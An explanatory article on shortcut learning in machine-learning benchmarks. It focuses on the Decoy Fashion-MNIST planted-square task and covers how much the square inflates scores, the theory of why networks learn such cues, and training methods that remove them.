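# Shortcut solutions in benchmark datasets: how models score well without the intended reasoning

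## What a shortcut is and why models learn it

A program trained to recognise animals can reliably label cows in photographs where they stand on grass but fail when a cow is on a beach, because it has learned to detect mostly the grass.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped this case with many like it under the name shortcut learning. The problem matters most for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare machine-learning models, because a grass detector can earn the same score as a program that can recognise a cow.

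*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a benchmark as having four parts: a prediction problem, a fixed dataset, a measure of success and a public ranking. The dataset is split into a training set, which developers use to fit their model, and a test set, which they hold back to score it. Each example has a label, the answer that counts as correct. The most common measure is accuracy, the share of test examples the model labels correctly.

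Accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with. The chance baseline is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two equally likely answers and 10% with ten. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, and it can be much higher. If 78% of the birds in a dataset are land birds, a program that always answers "land bird" scores 78%.

A cue is a feature of the data that predicts the label even though the benchmark's designers did not want the answer to depend on it. Examples include the grass behind a cow, the word "not" in a sentence, and a grey square, added to pictures of clothing, whose shade indicates the type of garment. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a benchmark without the ability the designers set out to measure. The intended solution is the method they had in mind, such as recognising the cow by its body.

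Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task, so it can't be determined from the data alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines shortcuts this way. Whoever sets the task decides which input features are relevant, any correlation between another feature and the label is spurious, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The survey's running example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Relying on the background is a shortcut if the task is to classify the birds by their bodies, but relying on the body would be the shortcut if the task were to classify them by habitat.

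Spurious correlations also differ in where they come from. Some exist in the world. Water birds spend their time near water, so that correlation will appear in any representative sample of photographs. Others come from how the dataset was collected. If the photographer of the water birds signed every print, the signature would also predict the label, but a careful designer can remove that correlation by cropping out the signatures.

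Shortcuts differ from two other ways to get an undeserved score. A model that saw the test answers during training can recall them and needs no cue. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this problem as hard to control for when models train on the web. A program that tampers with the grader, for instance by overwriting the file that holds its score, doesn't need to answer the questions at all, whereas a shortcut produces correct answers.

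### Why an ordinary test misses a shortcut

Developers usually make a test set by shuffling all their data and setting a portion aside. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the average error on this set is a sound estimate of the average error on further examples of the same kind, provided that the test examples played no part in building the model, are independent draws from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. A test can meet all three conditions even if the model detects grass instead of cows. The model's high score then accurately predicts how it will do on more photographs from the same source, where the cows will again stand on grass, but concluding that it can recognise cows takes further evidence.

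Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use Patched-MNIST, a modified version of the MNIST handwritten digit dataset, in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and a small patch sits in the corner of 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones. A rule that ignores the digit and answers "low" whenever there is a patch and "high" otherwise is right 95% of the time in training. It is equally accurate on a matched test set, where the cue predicts the label as it does in training. On a randomised test set, where half the images of each kind have the patch and the cue carries no information about the label, the rule's accuracy falls to 50%. The difference between the two test accuracies, here 45 percentage points, is the shortcut gap.

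Geirhos and colleagues sort all possible rules by which tests they pass, and illustrate the scheme with a toy task of telling stars from moons. Most rules fail even on the training pictures. For example, "answer star if any pixel is white" fails because both shapes contain white pixels. Other rules, such as a memorised list of pictures, fit only the training pictures, and ordinary test sets are good at catching these. A smaller group of rules also passes the ordinary test. In the toy data, this group has at least three members: go by shape; count white pixels, since the moons are smaller; or go by position, since every star was at the top right or bottom left of its picture and every moon at the top left or bottom right.

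These three rules score the same on test data that matches the training data, so experimenters can tell them apart only by changing the pictures. When the shapes appeared in other places, the accuracy of the small three-layer network in the experiment fell to guessing, which showed that it had learned position. A network that had learned shape, the intended solution, would have stayed accurate.

Each changed test removes only the cue that it changes. Varying the size of the shapes would make the pixel counter fail but would not affect the position rule, so a good score on one randomised test set rules out only that one shortcut. Researchers can also withhold the part of each item that should matter and check whether the score stays high, as they do with partial-input baselines.

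### Clever Hans and the tank detector

The problem is older than computers. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language, but careful examination showed that he was responding to subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces. "Clever Hans behaviour" has since become another name for shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case in laboratory rats, citing a personal communication from the researcher Nicholas Rawlins. The rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the different paints. In both cases someone exposed the shortcut by removing the cue, as a randomised test set does.

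An often-told story about shortcut learning, probably false, says that the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The network classified held-back photographs perfectly but failed on the Army's own. Someone then noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story going back decades and found no original source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs, the feature the network relied on, and the type of tank (American, Soviet or plywood).

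The most likely origin of the tank story is an audience question at a meeting in Los Angeles. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that some fifty years earlier he had suggested there that a tank-detecting network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. No one seems to have confirmed his suggestion. A real tank-recognition project of the period, by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, appears to have processed its photographs in a way that removes overall brightness. Branwen advises dropping the story and citing documented cases.

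### Why training finds the cue

Training adjusts a network's weights, its internal numbers, in small steps that reduce the average error on the training set. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that this error does not measure which feature the network relies on. In Patched-MNIST, responding to the patch already removes most of the error. The remaining error comes from the one image in twenty where the patch is misleading, and the push towards using the digit's shape comes mainly from these images.

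A network often relies on a feature other than the one that best predicts the label, so lowering the error alone does not explain which features it uses. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this by separating two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

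To study reliability and availability separately, the researchers built artificial data with two hidden features, the intended one and a shortcut cue. The intended feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The cue was less reliable, but they made it more available by multiplying its strength in the input. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, so that only excess reliance on the cue counted as bias. When the cue was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong as the intended feature, the networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and deeper networks showed more of this bias than shallow ones.

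Experiments with images gave the same result. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, relied too heavily on the circle when it was the larger shape, even when the square was more predictive. Size in the image therefore contributes to availability, which helps explain why backgrounds are such effective cues, because they fill most of a photograph. When Hermann and colleagues shrank the backgrounds in Waterbirds or removed their colour, networks correctly classified more of the birds on mismatched backgrounds.

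Shah and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2020. They joined two images into one, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half alone was enough to determine the label. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), their networks depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph for another had no effect. But the 2026 paper also finds that the top-ranked components of what such networks learn do respond to the photograph, so it may be an overstatement to say that the networks ignore the harder feature completely.

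### The directions a network learns first

Lim and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why networks learn the cue first. When training corrects a network's answer on one image, the same weight change also shifts its answers on other images, especially similar ones. If thousands of images share a patch, a correction on any of them shifts the answers on the rest in the same direction, and the corrections add up. They add up much less for a pattern that varies from image to image, such as the shape of a handwritten 7. The network therefore learns some patterns faster than others, and in a dataset with a strong cue, it learns the patterns produced by the cue fastest.

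This description is based on a table called the neural tangent kernel. For every pair of examples, it records how strongly a correction on one changes the output on the other. The table's eigenvectors are independent directions, each a pattern of answers over the whole training set, and each direction has an eigenvalue λ. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the error remaining along a direction after time t is the starting error multiplied by e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If one direction's eigenvalue is ten times another's, training removes about 65% of the error along the first direction in the time it takes to remove 10% along the second.

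Lim and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for a simplified case, a linear network (one whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs) trained on data that fall into clusters. Directions that point towards clusters with more examples have larger eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, the big clusters are the images in which cue and label agree, so the cue lies along directions the network learns quickly. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that in a set of coloured digits, the difference between red and green accounted for 25.43% of all the variation in the raw data.

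Speed matters more because the intended feature never catches up in this model. When the clusters lie at right angles, the final weight on a cluster's direction is πm/(S + πm²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and S is the average scatter of examples around their centres. With m = 1 and S = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. If the scatter is only 0.01, the weights become 0.98 and 0.83, so the big cluster's relative advantage is much smaller.

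That dependence on scatter is relevant to an apparent conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who used the same kernel theory to prove that linear networks have no bias towards available features, while networks with a simple nonlinear unit, the ReLU, do. The results differ partly because Hermann and colleagues varied the strength of a feature, while Lim and colleagues varied the share of examples that carry it. The earlier analysis also assumes very little scatter, which Lim and colleagues consider risky for real data.

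Their own measurements on nonlinear networks fit the theory unevenly. They score availability by how closely a way of labelling the data lines up with the fast directions. Enlarging the patch in Patched-MNIST from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels raised the score, as the theory predicts. In coloured digits, the cue scored 0.098 higher than the true label, with a spread of 0.013 over five runs. In Waterbirds, the lead was only 0.015 with a spread of 0.045 under the usual training objective, and 0.018 with a spread of 0.008 under squared error, so the support from photographs is much weaker. The score can also miss a shortcut when several compete. On a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, a network trained from scratch first classified every bird as a land bird, the majority answer, and its later predictions matched the background, which had scored low.

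The kernel theory is also limited because it treats the network as infinitely wide, which keeps the table of influences fixed during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) dropped this assumption in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their task, the label depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ, so neither input helps predict it alone. A third input matches the label in nearly every example. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer network picks up the third input first, and exponentially fast. This hinders learning of the intended rule, because the network already answers most examples correctly by a wide margin and has little error left to learn from. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and 0% where it doesn't, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the intended rule if the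 third input were absent.

The proof holds only if the share of misleading examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the intended rule but also keeps the shortcut.

### More data and earlier training

Whether more training data stops a model from using a shortcut depends on how often the cue is wrong. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the length of the rule plus N times the average length of the corrections for its mistakes, where N is the number of training examples. A rule based on a digit's colour is shorter than one based on its shape, so colour gives the shorter description when N is small. Each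 example on which colour misleads adds to the corrections, and past some N the shape rule gives the shorter description. In experiments with coloured digits, the dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated closely with the predicted sizes (0.976).

The same formula implies that more data from the same source will never stop a model from using a cue that is always right. The correction term for that cue is zero at any N, so the simpler rule keeps the lower total. More data can even cause a network to switch to a shortcut. Marty and colleagues also added watermarks to the images, which predicted the label very well but took many examples to learn. Networks relied on the digit's shape at moderate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks at large ones.

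Availability also depends on what a network has already learned. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of dogs and cats in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. When trained from scratch, the network relied on colour. When it had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes dogs and cats, it relied more on the animal itself.

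## The Fashion-MNIST patch task and how it inflates scores

The Fashion-MNIST patch task is an image-recognition test in which experimenters add a small square to every picture of a garment. The square's shade, colour or position indicates the type of garment, so a model can predict the label from the square alone. Because the experimenters add this cue themselves, they know where it is and how well it predicts the label. They can also randomise it in the test set, without changing anything else, to measure how much the shortcut raises a model's score.

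Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) built *Fashion-MNIST* from product photographs from Zalando, an online clothing retailer. It contains 70,000 grey images of garments, shoes and bags, each 28×28 pixels, with 7,000 images in each of ten classes. Fashion experts at Zalando assigned the labels. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf wanted a harder replacement for MNIST, on which the best networks already scored above 99.7%, and they kept MNIST's format and its split into 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.

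To make the Fashion-MNIST images, Xiao and colleagues trimmed the margins of each photograph, scaled the longer side to 28 pixels and centred the item, so the corners are often empty. They also inverted the brightness, which turned the light studio background almost black, so a grey square in a corner usually stands out.

The task is moderately hard without any square. Xiao and colleagues compared standard classifiers, and the best, a support vector machine, labelled 89.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.3% on MNIST. A neural network with one layer of 100 units reached 87.1%.

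### How the square encodes the class

The square is slightly older than Fashion-MNIST. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) first added it to MNIST digits in *Right for the Right Reasons* and called the result Decoy MNIST. They put a 4×4 square in a random corner of each training image. Its shade was 255 − 25y, where y is the digit and the scale runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so a 0 got a white square and a 9 got a dark grey one. The test images also had squares, but with random shades.

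*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) applied the recipe to Fashion-MNIST. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) used the same combination, now usually called Decoy Fashion-MNIST. Fashion-MNIST numbers its classes from 0 to 9, so the formula gives each type of garment its own shade.

| Class number | Garment | Shade of the square in training |
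|---|---|---|
| 0 | T-shirt or top | 255 |
| 1 | Trousers | 230 |
| 2 | Pullover | 205 |
| 3 | Dress | 180 |
| 4 | Coat | 155 |
| 5 | Sandal | 130 |
| 6 | Shirt | 105 |
| 7 | Sneaker | 80 |
| 8 | Bag | 55 |
| 9 | Ankle boot | 30 |

A program could label every training image correctly by inverting the formula and computing the class as (255 − shade)/25. It would need only the square's 16 pixels, about 2% of the image's 784. The square is most useful where the garments look alike. A shirt can resemble a T-shirt, but the shades of their squares are 150 levels apart.

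The cue is a little harder for a network to extract because the square can appear in any of the four corners and the shades of neighbouring classes differ by only 25 levels. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) specifies that the corner and the shade are random in the test set. The corner is also random in training, so the square carries information about the class only through its shade.

Other researchers have varied the task. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) put a square in all four corners of every MNIST digit, so the shade always appeared in the same places. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) used the original Decoy MNIST and also adapted the idea to skin photographs and film reviews. In the reviews, one of two inserted words takes the place of the square, and in the test set the word and its position are random.

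### How far accuracy falls

Ross and colleagues trained a small network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On ordinary MNIST, it labelled 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images correctly. On Decoy MNIST, its accuracy was 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the randomised test set. In one example, the network labelled a 7 as a 3, and two methods for identifying the pixels behind a prediction both highlighted the square.

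Teso and Kersting used the same network settings on Fashion-MNIST, and accuracy on the randomised test set was 48%. A network that used only the square would have scored 10%, so their claim that the squares "completely fool the network" is an overstatement. The 10% figure follows because the test set contains equal numbers of all ten classes and the shade is unrelated to the class, so whatever answer a shade leads to is right for one image in ten. Ross and colleagues do not specify how they drew the random shades, but the figure holds for any method that ignores the class.

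Friedrich and colleagues provide the most useful figures because they also trained the same kind of network on pictures without squares. They used a simple convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and averaged its scores over five runs. Without squares, it scored 98.7% on the training set and 89.1% on the test set. With squares, it scored 99.5% on the training set and 58.3% on the randomised test set.

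The difference between the last two figures, 41.2 points, overstates the damage from the square. Networks usually fit their training pictures better than new ones, and even without squares, accuracy dropped by 9.6 points from training to test. Comparing the two test scores avoids this gap and gives a loss of 89.1 − 58.3 = 30.8 points from the square, or about 3,080 of the 10,000 test images. The remaining 0.8 points come from the rise in training accuracy, from 98.7% to 99.5%.

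The square also hides 16 pixels of each picture, which could lower accuracy by itself. That effect must be very small, since networks trained to ignore the square still reach the full 89% on the same test images.

On MNIST, the same square lowered the convolutional network's score by 19.9 points, from 98.8% to 78.9%. A likely reason for the smaller drop is that digits are easier to recognise than clothes. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the intended feature is more available in MNIST, so it competes better with the cue.

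### How many predictions follow the square

A simple model turns the lost points into an estimate of how often the network used the square. Suppose that a share q of its predictions follow the square and all the others follow the garment. On the randomised test set, predictions that follow the square are right 10% of the time. Those that follow the garment should be right 89.1% of the time, as in the network trained without squares. The overall accuracy is then

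58.3 = 10q + 89.1(1 − q)

which gives q = (89.1 − 58.3)/(89.1 − 10) = 30.8/79.1, or about 39%. The accuracy of 58.3% had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over the five runs, and moving it up or down by that much changes the estimate to 36% or 42%.

The same calculation works for the other experiments. Teso and Kersting give no score for pictures without squares, so the table uses 87%, the accuracy of similar small networks in the original Fashion-MNIST comparison.

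| Experiment | Pictures | Test accuracy without squares | Accuracy with randomised squares | Estimated share following the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | MNIST | 96% | 55% | 48% |
| Friedrich and colleagues | MNIST | 98.8% | 78.9% | 22% |
| *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* | MNIST, four squares | 98.7% | 72.5% | 30% |
| Teso and Kersting | Fashion-MNIST | 87% (borrowed) | 48% | 51% |
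| Friedrich and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 89.1% | 58.3% | 39% |

These estimates assume that each prediction follows either the square or the garment, but a network can combine evidence from both. It might recognise an obvious ankle boot regardless of the square and use the square only to decide between a shirt and a T-shirt. In that case, the predictions that follow the garment are mostly the easy ones, and they are right more than 89.1% of the time. If they were always right, the estimate for Fashion-MNIST would rise from 39% to 46%. Training with squares could also make the network worse at recognising clothes. If its accuracy on the predictions that follow the garment were only 80%, the estimate would fall to 31%.

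Experimenters can avoid this assumption by making the cue always point to a wrong answer. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) did so with artificial images that combine four shapes with four textures. The correct label was the shape, but in training each shape usually appeared with its own texture. In the conflict test, each shape had another shape's texture, so a network's answer showed whether it had relied on shape or texture.

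A small convolutional network scored 89.4% when texture and shape matched. On the conflict test, it gave the right shape for 5.6% of the images and the answer indicated by the texture for 87.9%. A small vision transformer, which divides an image into tiles and relates each tile to all the others, scored 100% on matching images. On conflicting images, it scored 3.8% and gave the texture's answer for 93.7%.

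A conflict test produces lower scores than a randomised test because the cue in a conflict test is never right, even by chance. With four classes, a program that used only the texture would score 25% on a randomised test and 0% on a conflict test, so scores from the two tests are not comparable.

### Why training accuracy cannot replace a matched test

The Decoy experiments above don't measure the shortcut gap directly. They include only a randomised score, because every test image had a square of random shade. Training accuracy is the nearest substitute for a matched score, but a poor one, because it partly reflects how closely the network has fitted the training images and is so high without squares that it has almost no room to rise.

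On a matched test set, accuracy could rise from 89.1% towards 100% even though the network would be no better at recognising clothes. This inflation would mislead a benchmark's users. A program that only inverted the formula would score 100% and rank above every classifier in the original comparison.

Under the either-or model, Friedrich and colleagues' network would score about 93% on a matched test, making the shortcut gap 35 points. If the network instead combined the two sources of evidence and scored almost 100%, the gap would be nearly 42 points. We can't tell from the published figures which is right.

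A matched test can also mislead developers before they publish any score. Developers often compare versions of a model on a validation set, which is data they hold back from training. Ross and colleagues warn that validation accuracy may be a poor guide to test accuracy when the training and validation data share a misleading cue. If the validation set has matched squares, developers could choose the version that relies on the square most.

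### When the position of the square gives the class

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, did use a matched test. They added a 4×4-pixel square, always white and positioned according to the image's class, to Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and two datasets of colour photographs. They then tested each network on new images with the same squares and on images without squares.

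They compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons (networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer). Accuracy was almost perfect on the matched test and much lower without squares. The drop was largest for vision transformers and smallest for convolutional networks on all four datasets. The estimates in the table above are consistent with this ordering for perceptrons and convolutional networks, although they come from separate studies with different training settings.

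Higher learning rates and longer training also made the drop larger. Suhail and Sethi attribute the effect of the learning rate to networks settling quickly on whatever pattern is easiest to learn. They also used a second network to reconstruct images typical of what each classifier had learned. The reconstructions from convolutional networks contained recognisable features of the objects, while those from vision transformers were heavily distorted and consisted mostly of traces of the squares.

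Removing the square is a different test from randomising it. With random squares, a network that uses both the square and the garment gets a misleading cue in nine images out of ten. Without a square, no cue conflicts with the garment, so accuracy probably drops less. But the network was never trained on images without a square, which could itself lower its accuracy. The difference that Suhail and Sethi measured is therefore close to the shortcut gap but not identical to it.

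*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026), a later version, adds cues based on intensity. Convolutional networks with low learning rates were again the most resistant. Vision transformers without positional encodings, the signals that indicate where each tile belongs, made almost no use of the objects in the images. This may be because a garment's shape is hard to work out from unordered tiles, while the brightness of a single tile is still easy to detect.

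### When the square is only sometimes right

In Decoy Fashion-MNIST, the square matches the class in every training image. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) varied how often it does. They cut the items out of Fashion-MNIST images, resized and rotated them, and pasted them at random positions on small colour photographs. A coloured square in the upper-left corner matches the class with probability p, which they set to 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Each version has 20,000 training images, a matched test set of 5,000 images with the same p, and a randomised test set of 5,000 images with p = 0.1, chance level for ten classes.

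A program that uses only the square will score p on the matched test, because that is how often the square indicates the correct class. It will score 10% on the randomised test, so its shortcut gap is 40 points at p = 0.5, 70 points at p = 0.8 and 85 points at p = 0.95.

The two tests together also make it easier to estimate q, how often a network follows the square. Let g be its accuracy when it follows the garment. In the either-or model, the matched score is qp + (1 − q)g and the randomised score is 0.1q + (1 − q)g. The difference between them is q(p − 0.1), which doesn't depend on g. At p = 0.95, for instance, a gap of 17 points would mean that the network follows the square in 20% of its predictions. This estimate doesn't need a second network trained without squares, but it still assumes that each prediction follows only one of the two features.

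The best possible classifier for the matched test would use the square too. If the mismatched squares are spread evenly over the other nine colours, the coat colour appears on a coat with probability p and on a pullover with probability (1 − p)/9. The ratio, 9p/(1 − p), is 9 at p = 0.5, 36 at p = 0.8 and 171 at p = 0.95. Suppose that, ignoring the square, an item is five times more likely to be a pullover than a coat, but its square has the coat colour. Even at p = 0.5, "coat" is the better answer on matched data. On randomised data the square adds no information, and the same answer is usually wrong.

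Dembinsky and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on these data. As p increased, its accuracy rose on the matched test and fell on the randomised one. The fall was steepest when the cue was the coloured square or a colour tint over the whole image, and smaller when it was the background photograph.

They also tested the networks on images that contained only the garment or only the cue. Networks trained with squares scored higher on the square alone than on the garment alone, even at p = 0.5. Networks trained with backgrounds or tints mostly scored higher on the garment alone when p was low, but as p increased, they came to score higher on the cue alone.

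The result for the square at p = 0.5 shows that the networks had learned the cue, but it doesn't prove that they relied on it too much. When an image contains only a square, even the best possible classifier would use the square to choose its answer, and in this test the square always matched the correct class. The fall in accuracy on the randomised test is better evidence of how much the shortcut harms performance.

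Lim and colleagues found that networks partly learned the intended feature in Patched-MNIST and in a set of coloured digits, where the cue is also sometimes wrong. Predictions matched the cue more often than the true label only early in training. Even so, final accuracy on the coloured digits was about 92%, compared with more than 98% on ordinary MNIST.

The size of the gap also depends on how many classes have a cue. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) added a watermark to all the 6s in a sample of MNIST and to no other digit. The matched test set follows the same rule, while the randomised one has the watermark on 20% of all images, regardless of digit.

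A network that recognises the other nine digits perfectly but answers "6" exactly when there is a watermark would score 100% on the matched test. If one image in ten is a 6, it would score 74% on the randomised test, because it would mislabel the 18% of images that are other digits with a watermark and the 8% that are sixes without one. The gap is only 26 points, although the network has learned nothing about the shape of a 6.

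### Planted squares and natural cues

Planting the square makes cause and effect unusually clear. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same garments with and without the square, so the square must account for the 30.8-point loss. The experiment can't show how often cues this strong occur in natural data. A square that always indicates the correct class in training is an extreme case, and a natural cue can also overlap with the object, which makes it harder to isolate. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that their planted cues simplify real confounding.

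Results for one planted cue may not apply to another. Convolutional networks were the most resistant to white squares, but the small convolutional network in the shape and texture experiment still classified nearly 88% of images by texture when the two cues conflicted. Dembinsky and colleagues also found a smaller effect for backgrounds than for squares. A ranking of networks by their resistance to a corner square is therefore weak evidence of how they will handle other cues, such as grass behind a cow.

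A randomised test also rules out only the cue it randomises. While studying coloured patches in real skin photographs, Friedrich and colleagues found that dark image corners might be a second shortcut. An unnoticed cue in Zalando's photographs could likewise have raised the 89.1% score on unaltered Fashion-MNIST.

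## Training models to ignore the patch

Researchers have tried two main ways to stop networks from relying on the square. Some add copies of each training image in which the square no longer matches the class. Others add a penalty to the training objective when a network's output depends on pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. Both methods require someone to know about the square first. Neither changes the benchmark, so a developer who uses neither can still get an inflated score on a test set where the square matches the class.

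### Adding copies with a random square

Teso and Kersting call the added images counterexamples. In their method, a user sees the network's prediction and a map of the parts of the image that most affected it. If the label is right but some highlighted pixels are irrelevant, the user marks them. A program then makes copies of the image with random values in the marked pixels and adds them to the training set under the same label. For Decoy Fashion-MNIST, they simulated a perfect user by randomising the square in copies of every training image.

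One copy per image raised accuracy on the randomised test set from 48% to 82%. More copies raised it above 85%, the score measured for the gradient penalty described below.

The copies work because they make the cue unreliable. If the random shades come from the same ten values as the originals, the square indicates the right class in every original and, on average, in one copy out of ten. With c copies per image, it is right in (1 + 0.1c)/(1 + c) of the training images, which is 55% for one copy, 32.5% for three and 25% for five. The network has to use the garment to label the remaining images correctly. Even with five copies, the square is right more often than the 10% expected by chance.

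Teso and Kersting also give a geometric argument for a linear classifier that keeps the widest possible margin between two classes. The copies that determine its boundary all lie at the same distance from it. Two such copies of the same image differ only in the square, by some vector δ. Equal distance means w·δ = 0, where w is the classifier's vector of weights. Several copies with different values of δ therefore push the weights on the square towards zero.

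The program can replace the marked pixels with values from another image of the same class. If the square were always in the same corner, this would put back a square of the same shade, and training on the copies would not help the network learn to ignore it.

### Penalising reliance on the square

Ross and colleagues designed Decoy MNIST to test a penalty they called "right for the right reasons". It is part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

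L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n stands for an image, k for a class and j for a pixel.

The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives class k. An image adds 0.1 to the loss if the network gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gives 10%.

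The second term penalises the model for relying on irrelevant pixels. The derivative measures how much the summed log probabilities of the classes would change if pixel j became slightly brighter. The mask Aₙⱼ is 1 for pixels that someone has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, so on this task only the square's 16 pixels count. If a small change in the square's shade has no effect on the output, the term is zero.

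The third term adds up the squares of the network's weights θᵢ, a standard way to keep the weights small and the network's output smooth. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties, and Ross and colleagues mostly set them to 1000 and 0.0001.

The method shrinks the gradients of irrelevant pixels rather than enlarging those of relevant ones, because a relevant pixel can properly have a small gradient. When a network is confident that a picture shows a boot, for example, slightly brightening the boot should barely change the output. No one knows in advance how large the gradients of relevant pixels should be.

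λ₁ is hard to choose because validation accuracy is a poor guide when the validation images have matched squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. An error of a factor of ten did little harm, but with a much larger value the second term overwhelmed the first, and the network did no better than chance. With a suitable value, accuracy on Decoy MNIST rose from 55% to the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST.

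Friedrich and colleagues compared several corrections on the same convolutional network. The table gives accuracy on the randomised test sets, except for the last row, which comes from data without squares.

| Training | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Penalty using Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% |
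| Reward for highlighting the object | 96.6% | 58.2% |
| No squares in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% |

The gradient penalty removed all of the square's measurable effect on Fashion-MNIST. The network trained with the penalty scored slightly higher than the one trained without squares, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Counterexamples removed nearly all of the effect. If each prediction follows either the square or the garment, their score implies that about 2% of predictions still followed the square, compared with 39% before the correction.

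The type of explanation also matters. Grad-CAM builds its map from a late layer of the network and enlarges it to the size of the image. This makes the map blurry, which may be why penalizing it worked less well against a square of 16 pixels.

### Why rewarding the right region can fail

The reward in the table comes from HINT. A person marks the garment instead of the square, and training reduces the squared difference between the explanation and this mask. HINT did not improve the score on Fashion-MNIST, which was 58.2% with it and 58.3% with no correction.

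A network can use both the garment and the square. It could recognise from the outline that an item is a shirt or a T-shirt, then use the square's shade to tell which. Its explanation would highlight plenty of the garment, and it would label every training image correctly, so neither part of the loss would penalise it much for using the square. HINT's formula counts highlighting outside the garment as an error, but the square is small and adds little to the total.

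However, one failure is weak evidence against rewards in general. HINT raised accuracy on digits from 78.9% to 96.6%. Friedrich and colleagues also found that accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose by 21 points when they marked only part of the relevant region. They suspect that rewarding the right region is not enough to overcome the square's influence, but that doesn't explain why a less complete mask would help. They suggest combining rewards with penalties.

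### How much marking the corrections need

People make mistakes when they mark images, so Friedrich and colleagues also tested poor masks. When only half of each square was marked, the gain from the gradient penalty on Fashion-MNIST fell from 31.1 points to 24.2, and the gain from counterexamples fell from 29.4 to 3.4. The unmarked half of the square kept its original shade in every copy, so eight pixels still identified the class throughout the training set.

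Another test used masks that covered neither the square nor the object. These masks should make no difference, and they changed results little for counterexamples (−1.2 points) and the gradient penalty (+1.4 points). But a penalty based on a different explanation method, contextual decomposition, gained 12.2 points with them. It gained 18.4 points with correct masks, so most of that improvement may have had nothing to do with what the person marked.

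The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen marked images to stop the network from relying on the square, considerably fewer than counterexamples did. Both methods also worked on a network that had already learned the shortcut over 50 passes through the data, so developers who discover a cue may not have to retrain from scratch.

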